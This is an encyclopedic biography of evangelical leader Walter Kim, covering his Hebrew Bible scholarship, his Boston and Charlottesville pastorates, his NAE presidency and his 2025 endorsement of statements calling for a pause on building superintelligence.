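# Walter Kim: pastor, scholar and evangelical leader, and his public position on AI

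## Education, scholarship and church posts before 2020

Walter Kim is an American pastor and scholar of the Hebrew Bible. Since January 2020 he has led the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), a US umbrella body for about 40 Protestant denominations. Evangelicals are Protestants who stress personal conversion, the authority of the Bible, Christ's death for sin and active witness to the faith. In October 2025 Kim signed two documents against building superintelligence (AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks) until it is safe and the public wants it. His view drew notice because he speaks for millions of churchgoers and because his background is in ministry and ancient languages, not computer science.

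### From medicine to the ministry

Kim's parents emigrated from South Korea to the United States in 1966. He spent his first eight years in a Korean American community in New York City, then moved with them to Uniontown, a faded industrial town in western Pennsylvania. Harvard Magazine describes his parents as non-believers. But Kim has spoken of a loosely Christian home and of "backing into evangelicalism", according to Christianity Today's *National Association of Evangelicals' New President Hopes to Bring Together a Movement* (2019).

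The summer before high school, Kim joined a youth programme run by a Baptist pastor, who took the group to see *Star Wars*. Afterwards the pastor asked whether Obi-Wan Kenobi's death, which lets the others escape, reminded them of anyone. Kim told Harvard Magazine that he prayed there in the parking lot to accept Christ as his saviour. The National Association of Evangelicals' profile of him says the conversation planted a seed and places his conversion a couple of years later, at a Korean-American Presbyterian conference. That conversion was "charismatic", meaning it involved an intense felt experience of the Holy Spirit. Kim gave the same two-stage version to Christianity Today in 2019. The accounts largely agree on what happened but differ on which moment counts as the conversion.

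Kim went to Northwestern University, near Chicago, intending to become a doctor. He likes to joke that the only predestination his household believed in was that he would enter medicine. His model was Albert Schweitzer, the Alsatian theologian and physician, who seemed to show that a person could be both. Kim enjoyed his medical studies, but he enjoyed leading Bible studies and talking to friends about Jesus more, and he switched his major to philosophy and history.

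After graduating he joined Cru, a parachurch ministry (one that works alongside churches but is not a church), and served as a chaplain with its chapter at Yale. Harvard Magazine makes clear that the post was with Cru, although several short biographies call him simply a chaplain at Yale University, which could suggest that the university employed him.

Kim and his wife then attended Regent College, a graduate school of theology in Vancouver, between 1993 and 1998, according to *Regent grad recently elected president of National Association of Evangelicals* on the website Church for Vancouver. He earned a Master of Divinity (MDiv), the standard professional degree for ministers. He also served as a pastor at a Korean Canadian church in the city, according to Regent College's *Walter Kim*, though most other profiles omit this post. He had already spent time in Baptist, Korean Presbyterian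 and Midwestern evangelical settings. At Regent he added Reformed theology, the Protestant tradition that goes back to John Calvin and to which both of his later American churches belong.

### Harvard and the study of insults

Kim entered Harvard's doctoral programme in Near Eastern languages and civilizations in 1998 and received his PhD in 2007. He went there to become a professor, and thought that Christians at research universities could keep up what he called "a faithful dialogue with broader society".

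The field covers the languages, literature, archaeology and history of the region roughly from Egypt to Mesopotamia. A student of the Bible in such a department reads Hebrew scripture alongside the writings of Israel's neighbours and asks what a text meant to people who lived among them. In seminary, by contrast, the aim is usually to draw out doctrine for the church. Kim had already been to seminary, and he said he wanted a more direct understanding of the Bible's world. He also studied linguistics and cultural anthropology. He later used the same comparative approach when he argued about AI, reading the opening of Genesis against ancient ideas of kingship.

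Kim summarized his dissertation, "The Language of Verbal Insults in the Hebrew Bible", as a study of how people in the ancient Near East "used concepts of honor and shame in social dynamics". Where standing depends on public esteem, a speaker uses an insult to try to lower the target's standing in front of witnesses, and the target or the target's friends must answer or accept the loss.

A scene in the second book of Samuel illustrates the mechanism. King David is fleeing a revolt by his son Absalom when a man named Shimei, from the family of the previous king, Saul, comes out to meet him. In the translation at Biblia's *2 Samuel 16:5–13*, Shimei throws stones at David in full view of the king's soldiers, calls him a "man of bloodshed" and declares that God has taken the kingdom from him and given it to Absalom. The abuse is therefore also a claim that David has no right to rule. Abishai,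 one of David's men, responds without disputing the charge. He asks why "this dead dog" should curse the king, treating Shimei as too lowly to need an answer.

The taunts between David and Goliath, in the first book of Samuel, work in a similar way. Each man threatens to leave the other's side unburied for wild animals to eat, a disgrace that would continue after death. Hale (2020), in a master's thesis at the University of Glasgow, found that these threats resemble many others across the Hebrew Bible in their wording, syntax and themes. This suggests that speakers could draw on a stock of conventional insults instead of inventing them on the spot. Both scenes illustrate the subject, not Kim's findings. His public remarks about the dissertation cover only the general themes of honour, shame and power.

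Kim also told Harvard Magazine that people still use language "to exert power and to caricature others", and that understanding differing cultural values is vital to a democracy. He was speaking about three years into his NAE presidency, when critics on the left and the right were caricaturing evangelicals, including him. His remarks are better evidence of how he now uses his scholarship than of what he argued in 2007.

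Kim never took up the full academic career he had planned, because he became more and more active in a church across the river while writing his dissertation. He still did some scholarly work. He taught classes at Boston College and at Harvard, and Faith Angle's *Walter Kim* lists contributions to the *Encyclopedia of Hebrew Language and Linguistics*, the *Archaeological Study Bible* and *The Soul of Medicine*.

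### Park Street Church, Boston

Twelve women and fourteen men founded Park Street Church in 1809 (Park Street Church, 2023). The church stands on the Freedom Trail, Boston's walking route of historic sites, and has long taken up public questions. William Lloyd Garrison, the abolitionist journalist, gave his first public speech against slavery from its pulpit in 1829. According to Harvard Magazine, the country's first ministry to prisoners also grew out of the congregation, and the local branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, later met in its building.

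Harold Ockenga, senior minister of Park Street in the mid-twentieth century, helped to found the NAE and became its first president in 1942, long before Kim joined the church's staff and later ran the NAE himself. With the evangelist Billy Graham, Ockenga went on to build many of modern American evangelicalism's other core institutions, including Fuller Theological Seminary, the aid agency World Relief and the magazine Christianity Today.

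The Kims were active at Park Street Church from 2002 to 2017, which fits the "15 years" that the NAE and Christianity Today both give. His rank during that time is less clear. Harvard Magazine describes him as serving among a group of co-pastors and then becoming "the primary pastor". The church's *2015 Annual Report* lists him as Associate Minister, and its *Annual Report 2016* lists him as Lead Minister. Gordon Hugenberger held the top post, Senior Minister, in both years.

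Hugenberger announced his retirement in June 2016, and the search for a successor took more than three years. *Search Committee Report* (Rix, Abraham and colleagues, 2020) counted Hugenberger as the church's fifteenth senior minister and proposed Mark Booker as the sixteenth, so Kim never held that office, which had once been Ockenga's. "Primary pastor" is a fair but loose description of a lead minister during a transition.

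According to the annual reports, Kim and Hugenberger preached a joint series on the church's basic doctrines early in 2015, accompanied by question sessions after each morning service and 13 membership classes. On 26 April the church received a record 132 new members, from 18 countries. Kim then returned to a sermon series on the Gospel of John. He also reported on a redesign of Sunday evenings, with a shorter service followed by classes on subjects such as prayer and hospitality. Average evening attendance had dropped from 816 in 2004 to 263 in 2015, and Hugenberger attributed the church's wider decline almost entirely to a loss of students.

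The Sunday evening congregation helped the Fletcher-Maynard Academy, a Cambridge school with many low-income families, launch its first science fair in 2013. In November 2015 about 100 people spent a Saturday there painting rooms and cleaning playgrounds. In 2016 Kim reported on a Lent course about God in the Old Testament and "Generous Justice", whose members wrote more than 100 letters to prisoners in South Africa. The course challenged the popular picture of the Old Testament God as wrathful and remote. Kim answered that this God frees people from bondage and calls them to compassion, and the letters were meant as practice in both.

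Kim and his wife also founded the church's disability ministry, Enable Boston. In 2015 Park Street Church explained the ministry by its belief that God creates each person in his image, so people with disabilities are a vital part of the congregation. This teaching comes from Genesis 1, and Christians commonly take it to mean that all people have equal worth, whatever their abilities. Kim's church work therefore involved this idea at least ten years before he signed anything about machines that might outperform people.

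In March 2015, Kim gave an interview to a blogger who used the name Religion Critic (2015), published as *Spotlight on Evangelical Christianity V*. The blogger had grown up evangelical, become an atheist and then lost patience with the more combative atheist authors. Kim began by asking the blogger questions. When the blogger offered the sociologist Émile Durkheim's definition of religion, as communities that share beliefs and rituals, Kim mostly accepted it but added a concern with the transcendent. He also welcomed study by social scientists. If Christianity is true, he argued, it should have good psychological effects, so Christians have no reason to fear an investigation of them.

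He conceded less on the limits of science. Strict empiricists hold that all knowledge comes from observation, and Kim pointed out that no observation could establish that principle. He said that everyone relies on some kind of faith and that atheists ought to be more candid about theirs. Before leaving, he worried aloud that he had said too much about psychology and sociology and too little about God. The blogger reconstructed the answers, so the exact wording is uncertain, and the page is unreliable on at least one fact, the size of the church. Religion Critic reported over 2,000 weekly worshippers and about 1,000 members. By the church's own count, average attendance in 2015 was nearer 1,200, and there were 1,473 active members at the end of 2016. Still, the answers resemble his later public work, in which he starts from the other person's terms, agrees with what he can and then says what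 he thinks is missing.

Kim joined the NAE's board in 2013 and hosted its annual meeting at Park Street in 2016. He wrote afterwards that many of the national leaders present had worshipped there as students or young professionals and had told him they were grateful.

### Trinity Presbyterian Church, Charlottesville

In August 2017 Kim moved to Trinity Presbyterian Church in Charlottesville, Virginia. The congregation had more than 1,000 members and belonged to the Presbyterian Church in America (PCA), a conservative Reformed denomination. Earlier that month, he was interviewing for a pastoral job on the weekend when white nationalists rallied in the city. One of them drove a car into a crowd, killing a woman and injuring dozens.

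Kim had spoken publicly about race before the Charlottesville rally. On an NAE podcast in 2016, he criticised American churches for either splitting into separate congregations along ethnic lines or forming mixed ones in which minorities give way to the dominant culture. He said the harder work was learning to love other people "in close proximity". A year after the rally, in an episode available on Podbean, he described a congregation that felt grief and an urge to repent, and wanted to act but was unsure how. He called the task both a sprint and a marathon and warned against treating it as a one-year project, saying, "The solution needs to match the longevity of the problem." His account was candid, but he offered no measure of what the church had achieved by then.

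His titles at Trinity changed too. The notes to that 2018 episode call him "pastor for executive leadership". The National Association of Evangelicals (NAE) shortened this to "pastor for leadership" when he became its president, and Faith Angle later listed him as the church's "teacher-in-residence". These look like successive or abbreviated names for a senior staff role. He kept the post when he took the presidency, as earlier NAE presidents had done with their own churches, although Harvard Magazine writes that he "was pastor of" Trinity before the NAE chose him, which could suggest that he ran the church alone and then left. During the pandemic he and his wife helped lead a Palm Sunday service that Trinity assembled from separate recordings. The Charlottesville post appears among his previous jobs only later, in the NAE's *Story of Embrace*.

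The profiles also differ on his standing as a minister. The National Association of Evangelicals gives the fullest account, describing Kim as an ordained minister in the PCA and a licensed minister in the Conservative Congregational Christian Conference, an association of self-governing churches. Ordination is a lasting admission to the ministry, while a licence is usually a narrower permission to preach and serve. Faith Angle mentions only the licence, and Regent College calls him an ordained minister without naming the body. None of the three gives a date for either credential. The two credentials match his two American pastorates, since Park Street is congregationally governed and Trinity is Presbyterian, so the shorter profiles are more likely incomplete than contradictory.

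## President of the National Association of Evangelicals since 2020

### What the association is

The NAE grew out of a meeting in St. Louis in April 1942, where 147 conservative Protestants set out to build their own national body. American Protestantism had by then split into two camps. Modernists, strong in the older "mainline" denominations, revised traditional doctrine to fit modern science and historical scholarship. Fundamentalists defended the old doctrine and often treated cooperation with modernists as betrayal. Harold Ockenga of Park Street and the other founders shared the fundamentalists' doctrine but not their belligerence. Carl McIntire, a New Jersey fundamentalist, wanted them to join a council he had started to oppose the mainline Federal Council of Churches. They refused because they thought direct confrontation was a poor strategy, according to the National Association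 of Evangelicals' *Connecting and Representing Evangelicals Since 1942*.

They also had the practical aim of getting radio airtime. CBS and NBC would not sell time to religious broadcasters but gave it free to "recognized" faith communities, and evangelicals had no national organisation for the networks to recognise. So the NAE lobbied almost from the start, with a Washington office from 1943, and its lobbying has gone well beyond church interests. The NAE's *Press*, a dated list of announcements, includes a 2010 joint call with Catholic bishops for action on New START, the US–Russian treaty limiting nuclear weapons. A year later the NAE board called for cuts in nuclear arsenals.

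The NAE's founders hoped for a much larger membership than they got. People at the 1943 convention had ties to nearly 50 denominations with perhaps 15 million members, but by 1945 only 15 small denominations had joined, with fewer than 500,000 members in total. The Southern Baptist Convention, the country's largest evangelical denomination, stayed out, and Black evangelicals formed a separate association in 1963. NAE membership reached nearly 4.5 million by 1990. The association now includes Pentecostals, Wesleyans, Mennonites and Presbyterians, along with colleges, ministries and single congregations. Most of the millions of people it represents belong only because their denomination does. The NAE also owns World Relief, which resettles refugees.

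The NAE's board of directors decides its positions. The board has more than 100 members and reserves a seat for every evangelical denomination with at least 5,000 people, Christianity Today reported in 2019. The directors meet twice a year and pass resolutions based on a 2004 policy guide, *For the Health of the Nation*, which names seven areas of public concern, including religious freedom, the protection of unborn life and care for the natural world. In March 2025, the directors passed a motion urging the government to keep up its foreign aid programmes, according to Christian Daily International's *US evangelical body calls for compassion and aid to help refugees*. Staff then take such positions to Congress, the courts and the White House, often in coalition with other groups. The NAE may hold back when the directors disagree. It has acknowledged "different opinions and commitments among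 our board members" on how to reconcile gay rights with religious liberty.

A president can therefore argue in public for what the board has resolved. He cannot endorse a candidate, because the NAE never does, according to its answers to common questions. He also cannot bind member denominations, which keep their own doctrine and government and are free to leave. When he signs an outside document, he commits himself and lends it the standing of his office, but does not commit the churches.

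That still leaves Kim a lot of room to interpret what "care for creation" means in practice. The NAE had fought over this before he arrived. Its chief lobbyist, Richard Cizik, read the 2004 guide as a mandate for action on climate change. In March 2007 James Dobson, a prominent Christian broadcaster, and other conservative leaders asked the board to make Cizik limit his remarks or resign. The board backed Cizik, who left at the end of 2008.

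### Kim's election

Kim joined the association's board in 2013 and served on working groups on church ethics, racial reconciliation and the politics of sexuality. The board elected him president on 17 October 2019, when he was 51, and he started in January 2020. He succeeded Leith Anderson, a Minnesota pastor who had steadied the association after an earlier president, Ted Haggard, resigned in 2006 amid allegations of sexual misconduct.

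Kim was the first person of colour to hold the post. At the same meeting the board chose John Jenkins, the Black pastor of a Maryland megachurch, as its chair. Kim told a panel at Princeton Theological Seminary that the NAE "did not show up as strongly as it should have" for the civil rights movement, and added, "I want to own that." Harvard Magazine reported the remark and also quoted him as saying that promoting racial justice is not "a discretionary choice".

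Kim at first combined the presidency with his job at Trinity, but the role later became full-time. He still held it in October 2026, when the National Association of Evangelicals also listed him as a board member of Christianity Today, World Relief and The Salvation Army USA.

### Elections, the Capitol riot and democracy

On 6 October 2020, a month before the presidential election, the NAE and World Relief launched a statement on civic responsibility, which they published as a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post*. Kim and the other signatories resolved to uphold a "comprehensive pro-life ethic", to seek racial justice and to "resist being co-opted by political agendas". In a follow-up letter in *Christianity Today*, Kim said that rallying around these principles would show outsiders that politics did not define evangelicalism.

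This was an old worry at the NAE. Ronald Reagan spoke at its conventions in 1983 and 1984, and in the 1990s its president, Don Argue, warned that evangelicals were in danger of becoming "the political arm of one party". In his statement, Kim objected to a party setting the agenda for the church. He did not ask evangelicals to leave politics, and he took sides on several contested questions.

Three months later rioters attacked the US Capitol, some carrying flags with Jesus's name near a gallows. The NAE denounced the violence. Kim called the attack a "deformation of our faith" and of the political life that a democracy needs. He went beyond a general condemnation of violence and criticised fellow believers for how they had used Christian symbols.

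In October 2023 the board of the National Association of Evangelicals passed a resolution affirming representative democracy and warning that political debate was "increasingly untethered from a shared factual basis". In a comment the association published with the resolution, Kim acknowledged that church leaders had contributed to the crisis "by what we have done and left undone". The phrase echoes a prayer of confession that many Protestants say on Sundays.

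### Vaccination and climate change

During the pandemic, Kim received a COVID-19 vaccine on camera for a video sponsored by the US Department of Health and Human Services. He called the vaccine "a gift from God" and getting vaccinated "one of the best expressions of loving our neighbors".

Kim argues that Jesus commands people to love their neighbours, that vaccination protects neighbours, and that Christians should therefore get vaccinated. Almost no evangelical would dispute the first claim. The second is about medicine, and a listener who distrusted public health officials could reject it without giving up any belief about the Bible.

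Kim reasoned similarly about the climate. In August 2022 the NAE released a report on how climate change affects poor people, a subject it had also published on in 2011. On the television programme *Amanpour & Company*, Kim called stewardship of God's creation "foundationally an expression of our faith". He also argued that environmental damage falls hardest on the people least able to bear it, so acting on it is also "a matter of solidarity". The second argument gives evangelicals who are wary of environmentalism another reason to care, because churches have long accepted a duty to the poor, though it still depends on the science being right.

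Kim's NAE has also taken conservative positions. It welcomed the end of federal abortion rights in 2022 and the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling for a wedding website designer, which it saw as a win for free speech. After the abortion ruling, the board passed a resolution on families that called on churches, businesses and government to support parents. Kim described it as a "north star" for serving "vulnerable parents who choose life", according to the National Association of Evangelicals. His premises led him to a conservative position on abortion, but also to call for practical help that people on the left could also support.

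### Immigration

Immigration has taken up more of Kim's presidency than any other public issue. He inherited the NAE's position in favor of comprehensive reform, which its board had backed in 2009. The issue is also personal for him because his father fled North Korea during the Korean War and missionaries helped his parents settle in the United States.

In 2022 the NAE joined a bipartisan coalition for immigration reform. Kim also wrote an article with a Catholic bishop and the president of the Southern Baptist Convention, arguing that the country could improve border security and fix its immigration system at the same time. The NAE republished the article's opening, in which the three men stress their theological and political differences before turning to what they agree on.

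The association has praised and criticised presidents of both parties over immigration, and Kim has been fairly consistent under both about the measures he supports. In June 2024 the association objected to Joe Biden's order closing the border, and less than two weeks later it celebrated a Biden policy meant to keep families together. In June 2025 it applauded a shift in Donald Trump's immigration policy, and that November it asked the Trump administration to reconsider a historically low cap on refugees.

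Kim's most formal alliance, the Evangelical-Catholic Dialogue on Immigration, first met on 24 March 2026. He co-chairs it with Bishop Brendan Cahill, who heads the migration committee of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, and each side supplies five other senior leaders. At the launch Kim spoke of "honoring the dignity of every person made in God's image", according to the National Association of Evangelicals. He also mentioned national security and said immigrants had "enriched our churches".

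In 2025, researchers working with the bishops' conference and World Relief estimated that more than 10 million Christians in the United States were vulnerable to deportation. Most were Catholic, but a sizable number were evangelical. This matters a good deal to Kim's case because enforcement could remove people from his members' own churches.

On 13 October 2026 Kim and Cahill issued a five-page joint statement, "A Call for Christian Compassion and Wisdom in the Immigration Debate". They argued that current enforcement had departed from the principles of human dignity, the protection of the family and the proper role of government, according to Christian Daily International's *Evangelical, Catholic leaders urge US Congress to widen legal immigration paths* (2026). They accepted that a government must protect its citizens and enforce reasonable immigration laws. They asked for targeted and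 humane border enforcement, clear legal routes to citizenship and efforts to keep families together.

They also asked for pastoral care for everyone in immigration detention, citing Matthew 25, where Jesus identifies himself with the prisoner and the stranger. About one in 12 believers in the country either risks losing legal status or lives with someone who does, they wrote, adding, "Their fear is our fear." Catholic Standard's *Catholic, evangelical leaders issue joint call for compassionate immigration reform* (2026) reports their claim that senior leaders of the two traditions had never before issued such a statement together. The claim is true only in a narrow sense, since more than 100 Catholic and evangelical leaders signed "A Christian Call for Immigration Reform" in 2013, as the U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops has noted. Kim and Cahill said that the content was not new but their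 unity was unusual.

The statement is a good example of how Kim works. He finds partners who disagree with him on many issues, settles on a biblical principle they share, concedes what he can to the other side of the political argument, and only then asks lawmakers for something. The NAE's letters on AI law take a similar approach.

### Whom does he represent?

Some of the sharpest opposition has come from the Presbyterian Church in America, the denomination of his own church in Charlottesville. On 22 June 2022 it voted by about 60% to 40% to leave the NAE, after rejecting earlier proposals to do so. The motion objected to the NAE having "frequently intermeddled in civil affairs", citing climate change, immigration and the death penalty, according to Religion News Service's *Presbyterian Church in America votes to leave National Association of Evangelicals* (2022). It singled out the Fairness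 for All Act, a bill the NAE had helped draft. The bill would give gay and transgender people federal protection from discrimination while giving religious organisations strong exemptions.

People voted to leave the NAE for different reasons. Carl Robbins, a PCA pastor, objected to "other churches speaking for us". David Coffin, another pastor, said his politics did not differ from the NAE's, but he thought churches had no proper role in strictly political questions. Coffin also conceded that Kim's position as head of the NAE made the vote "a little awkward", as Christianity Today's *Presbyterian Church in America Leaves National Association of Evangelicals* (2022) reported. Roy Taylor, who had run the PCA's national office for years and chaired the NAE's board, lodged a formal protest against the decision. By then Kim held his ministerial credentials with the Conservative Congregational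 Christian Conference, which remains represented on the NAE's board.

About three years into Kim's presidency, the podcaster Skye Jethani made a broader version of the complaint to him. Jethani said that the evangelicals with popular followings, who are less involved in academic and elite circles, tend to take positions opposite to the NAE's, and he quoted an old saying: "If the people aren't following, you ain't leading."

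Kim's answer to Harvard Magazine was that he is trying to reach the "millions of people in the movable middle", who he said want better information and are "open to experiences that inculcate empathy". This is a sensible aim for a persuader, but if these people still need persuading, Kim does not yet speak for them in the sense of repeating what they already think.

Kim has a stronger reply on immigration, where he can cite a survey the NAE co-sponsored with Lifeway Research. He said about 90% of evangelicals wanted strong borders and about 90% wanted families kept together. Nearly 80% supported a path to citizenship for long-settled undocumented immigrants who contribute to society. In Christian Daily International's *US evangelicals are widely misunderstood*, Kim said the "wings are often the loudest" while most evangelicals hold more nuanced views.

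The figures suggest that his position on immigration is not an eccentric minority view. They do not show what those evangelicals would choose when border enforcement and family unity conflict, which is when a politician needs to know. They also do not cover vaccines or the climate. Kim warned in the same interview that how pollsters frame a question shapes the answer.

Carl Trueman, a Presbyterian writer, argued in The Christian Post's *Does evangelicalism really exist?* (2026) that evangelicalism has "no agreed leadership structure" and no theological consensus, and that many Christians are most committed to their local church. On that view, no one could speak for evangelicals, including the NAE's president. Kim partly agrees, since he prefers the plural "evangelicalisms". But the NAE has members, a board and a voting procedure, so its president has a real but limited mandate from institutions,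 whatever individual churchgoers think.

Kim describes American evangelicals much as Jethani does. He said they are good at leading individuals to faith but lack "a rich theology for public life" and have "outsourced our discipleship to cable news and social media". If he is right, many of the churchgoers he represents take their politics from those sources rather than from him.

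## How he came to sign the 2025 superintelligence statement

### Earlier evangelical statements on AI

Other American evangelical leaders had taken positions on AI before Kim did. In April 2019 the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission, the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, released a statement of principles in 12 articles, each listing what the signers affirmed and denied. They accepted that AI could inform moral decisions but denied that people could hand responsibility for them to a machine, since only humans answer to God for what their tools do. David Brenner, a lawyer and founding member of the group AI and Faith, said in Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019) that the document was strong in theology but weaker on the practical issues.

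The signers wrote that "Christians must not fear the future or any technological development", because God rules history and no machine will ever replace human beings as bearers of his image. They asked for wisdom and humane use but did not ask developers to hold back more capable systems.

Kim does not seem to have signed the ERLC's 2019 AI statement. Strode (2019), in *ERLC's AI statement voices hope, concern*, counted nearly 70 signers and named about 20, but not Kim. Christianity Today's shorter list also omits him. Neither list is complete, so he could still have signed. In April 2019 Kim was still a pastor in Charlottesville, six months before the NAE elected him.

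The second statement was more political. On 21 May 2025 Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two pastors with ties to Donald Trump, sent him an open letter. They wanted the United States to win the AI race ("We must win") and favoured powerful tools for curing disease, but they opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They also suggested an advisory council that would include people of faith. It seems hard to win the race while rejecting such machines if the race is to build them, which is roughly how the White House understood it.

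According to Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, representatives of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, shared the letter with journalists. FLI also put it online, with a form for more Christian leaders to add their names. Walter Kim is not among the signers listed on FLI's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025). The only Kim listed there is Ray Kim, of the International Center for Religion & Diplomacy.

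### The magazine, the codex and the podcast

In 2025 the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE) devoted an issue of its magazine to AI. Jason Thacker, who had led the 2019 Southern Baptist project, wrote the cover article, about how AI may change people's understanding of what a human being is. In its introduction to the issue, the NAE listed lost jobs, upheaval in education, deepfakes and sexual exploitation among the dangers, and Bible translation among the benefits. AI was already having these effects or was plainly about to. The introduction does not mention superintelligence or human extinction.

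Kim brought both into "From Scrolls to Superintelligence", an essay that the National Association of Evangelicals published. He began with the history of the book. When Jesus read from Isaiah in the synagogue, he unrolled a scroll, the prestigious format of the day. But early Christians quickly adopted the codex, a stack of pages bound along one edge. It was easier to carry, let readers turn straight to a passage, and could hold gospels, histories and letters in one volume. Kim concluded that Christians can use technology "redemptively and missionally", meaning to serve God's purposes and spread the faith.

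Turning to the dangers, he wrote that AI is more than a "technological tweak" for planning holidays or preparing sermons, and that its more advanced forms raise concerns that "outpace theological and ethical deliberation". He cited a one-sentence statement that calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. He acknowledged that people disagree strongly about the risks and rewards, but said this was no reason for Christians to wait for others to sort things out.

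Kim credited the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton with leading the promotion of that statement. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organised it in 2023, and its *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes it as the center's own letter. Hinton was one of the most prominent signers. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported that he and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, headed the list, followed by the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Kim's mistake doesn't weaken his case, which was if anything stronger than he made it sound, because the people building the technology had signed the warning too.

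Early Christians' adoption of the codex supports Kim's claim that Christians can take up a new technology early and help shape its use, but it gives them no reason to hold a technology back. A book does nothing on its own, so early Christians could adopt the format first and think about it afterwards with little danger to anyone. Kim relied on the extinction warning to argue for restraint, though his essay did not call for any ban.

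On 15 July 2025 Kim interviewed Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and AI researcher who co-founded FLI, for the NAE's podcast. According to the NAE's transcript, Kim asked what principles might give wisdom "any hope in keeping up with the technology". In part of his answer, Tegmark said that people learned from their mistakes with cars, and that engineers came up with the seatbelt, the airbag and the traffic light after many people had died in crashes. He argued that this approach fails once a technology is so powerful that even one mistake is unacceptable, and that people then have to work out in advance what could go wrong and change the design to prevent it. He called this "safety engineering", not scaremongering, and said NASA did it before putting astronauts on top of tanks of explosive fuel.

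The example simplifies NASA's record, because the moon programme also learned from a disaster. A fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, and engineers redesigned the capsule afterwards. But NASA could try again after that loss, whereas Tegmark was worried about a failure that nobody could recover from. Rocket engineers also understood their machines well enough to list most of the ways they might fail. If nobody can do the same for a system that outthinks its designers, Tegmark's reasoning favours waiting until somebody can. FLI asked for something very close to that three months later.

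### Rome, 22 October 2025

Kim spent 21 and 22 October at the Rome Summit on Ethics and Artificial Intelligence with about 40 religious leaders, scholars and technologists. The American Security Foundation sponsored the summit. The foundation's founder, Tyler Deaton, said atheists help fund its work because they too want AI models to be neutral about faith. The other evangelicals included Moore and Gabriel Salguero, president of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition, who had signed the 2019 principles. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the pope on AI, helped open the meeting.

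The group met on the first day in a hall at the Vatican's German College. Deseret News (2025) reported that speakers had "grave concerns" about a winner-take-all race to artificial general intelligence and how few people were designing the systems. They also raised military uses, hacking and child sexual abuse. Gerrit Gong, a senior leader of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, presented a plan for four religious universities to test how accurately AI programs describe religions. The meeting's rules barred anyone from attributing session remarks without permission, so little is publicly known about what Kim contributed.

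Participants also rejected the common defence that AI resembles earlier technologies that people feared and then adapted to. They argued that AI is less neutral than most inventions because its designers are not neutral. This is in slight tension with the example of the codex, although Kim had also written that AI was no ordinary improvement.

On the second day, at the Chancellery Palace, the participants signed a ten-page Joint Statement on Ethics and Artificial Intelligence. Its five principles are accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity together with the common good. The signers asked for independent evaluation of AI systems and safeguards for children. Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* (2025) quotes their call for people to reject AI as a replacement for "human friends, romantic partners, and religious authorities". Above all, they wrote, people must refuse to worship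 AI, "no matter its achievements".

Most of this concerns chatbots and other systems already in use, but the signers' most drastic demand concerns superintelligence, which did not yet exist. They described a "collective moral red line" against building it before people agree that it is safe, that humans can control it and that the wider public wants it. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* quotes the passage at length. When the National Association of Evangelicals announced that Kim had signed, it listed the five principles and several of the safeguards but left out the red line. Members who read only the announcement would have learned that their president wanted ethical AI, but not that he wanted superintelligence delayed.

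The same announcement calls the document the "Rome Call for AI Ethics", but that is the name of an older text, which the Vatican launched in 2020 with Microsoft and IBM taking part. Benanti described its "core set of six principles" in an interview for AEI's *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The 2025 signers cited the Rome Call as a precedent, so the two must be different documents. The National Association of Evangelicals called the 2025 document the "Joint Statement on AI Ethics" in *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action*, which is about a follow-up meeting in 2026.

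Accounts also differ on the date of the signing. Christian Daily gives 23 October, but Deseret News (2025), which had a photographer in the room, gives Wednesday 22 October, as does Patheos. The later date may come from press releases such as the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead Sign Groundbreaking AI* (2025), which went out on the 23rd.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

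FLI also launched its own statement on 22 October. The signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and once there is "strong public buy-in".

The launch release, Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names Kim and Moore together as "evangelical leaders". They were in unusual company. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Prince Harry. Benanti signed too. Kim supplied a comment:

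- Racing to build superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters" would put at risk AI's potential to "alleviate suffering and enable flourishing".
- People should harness the technology to help others, "not rush to build machines and mechanisms we cannot control".

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) statement at 4:01 a.m. UTC on 22 October, just after six in the morning in Rome. The dates on FLI's website are misleading, as it lists the statement under 22 September 2025 and now dates the release 27 March 2026. Since the launch release includes Kim's comment, he had almost certainly agreed to sign FLI's statement before he signed the Joint Statement later that day. The summit may have strengthened his view, but the ceremony there cannot have led him to FLI.

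Few documented events bear on whether Tegmark persuaded Kim to sign. FLI was helping evangelical critics of AI reach the press by May, Kim interviewed Tegmark, its co-founder, in July, and he signed its statement in October. The interview plausibly made it easier for FLI to ask for his signature. The two October documents also define superintelligence in nearly the same words, and both make safety, control and public support conditions for developing it. Someone may have carried the language from one project to the other, or both groups may have drawn on the same earlier material.

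None of this shows that Tegmark or FLI changed Kim's mind. In his essay, Kim named Hinton, not Tegmark, as the source of the warning. The worry that technology was outrunning moral thought appears in that essay, in his question to Tegmark and in the NAE's announcement from Rome, so it looks like a settled theme of his own. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, a Wall Street Journal article (Kim, 2026), he gave a different reason for joining the Rome coalition. He wrote that a "pro-human worldview" to guide AI "won't emerge spontaneously".

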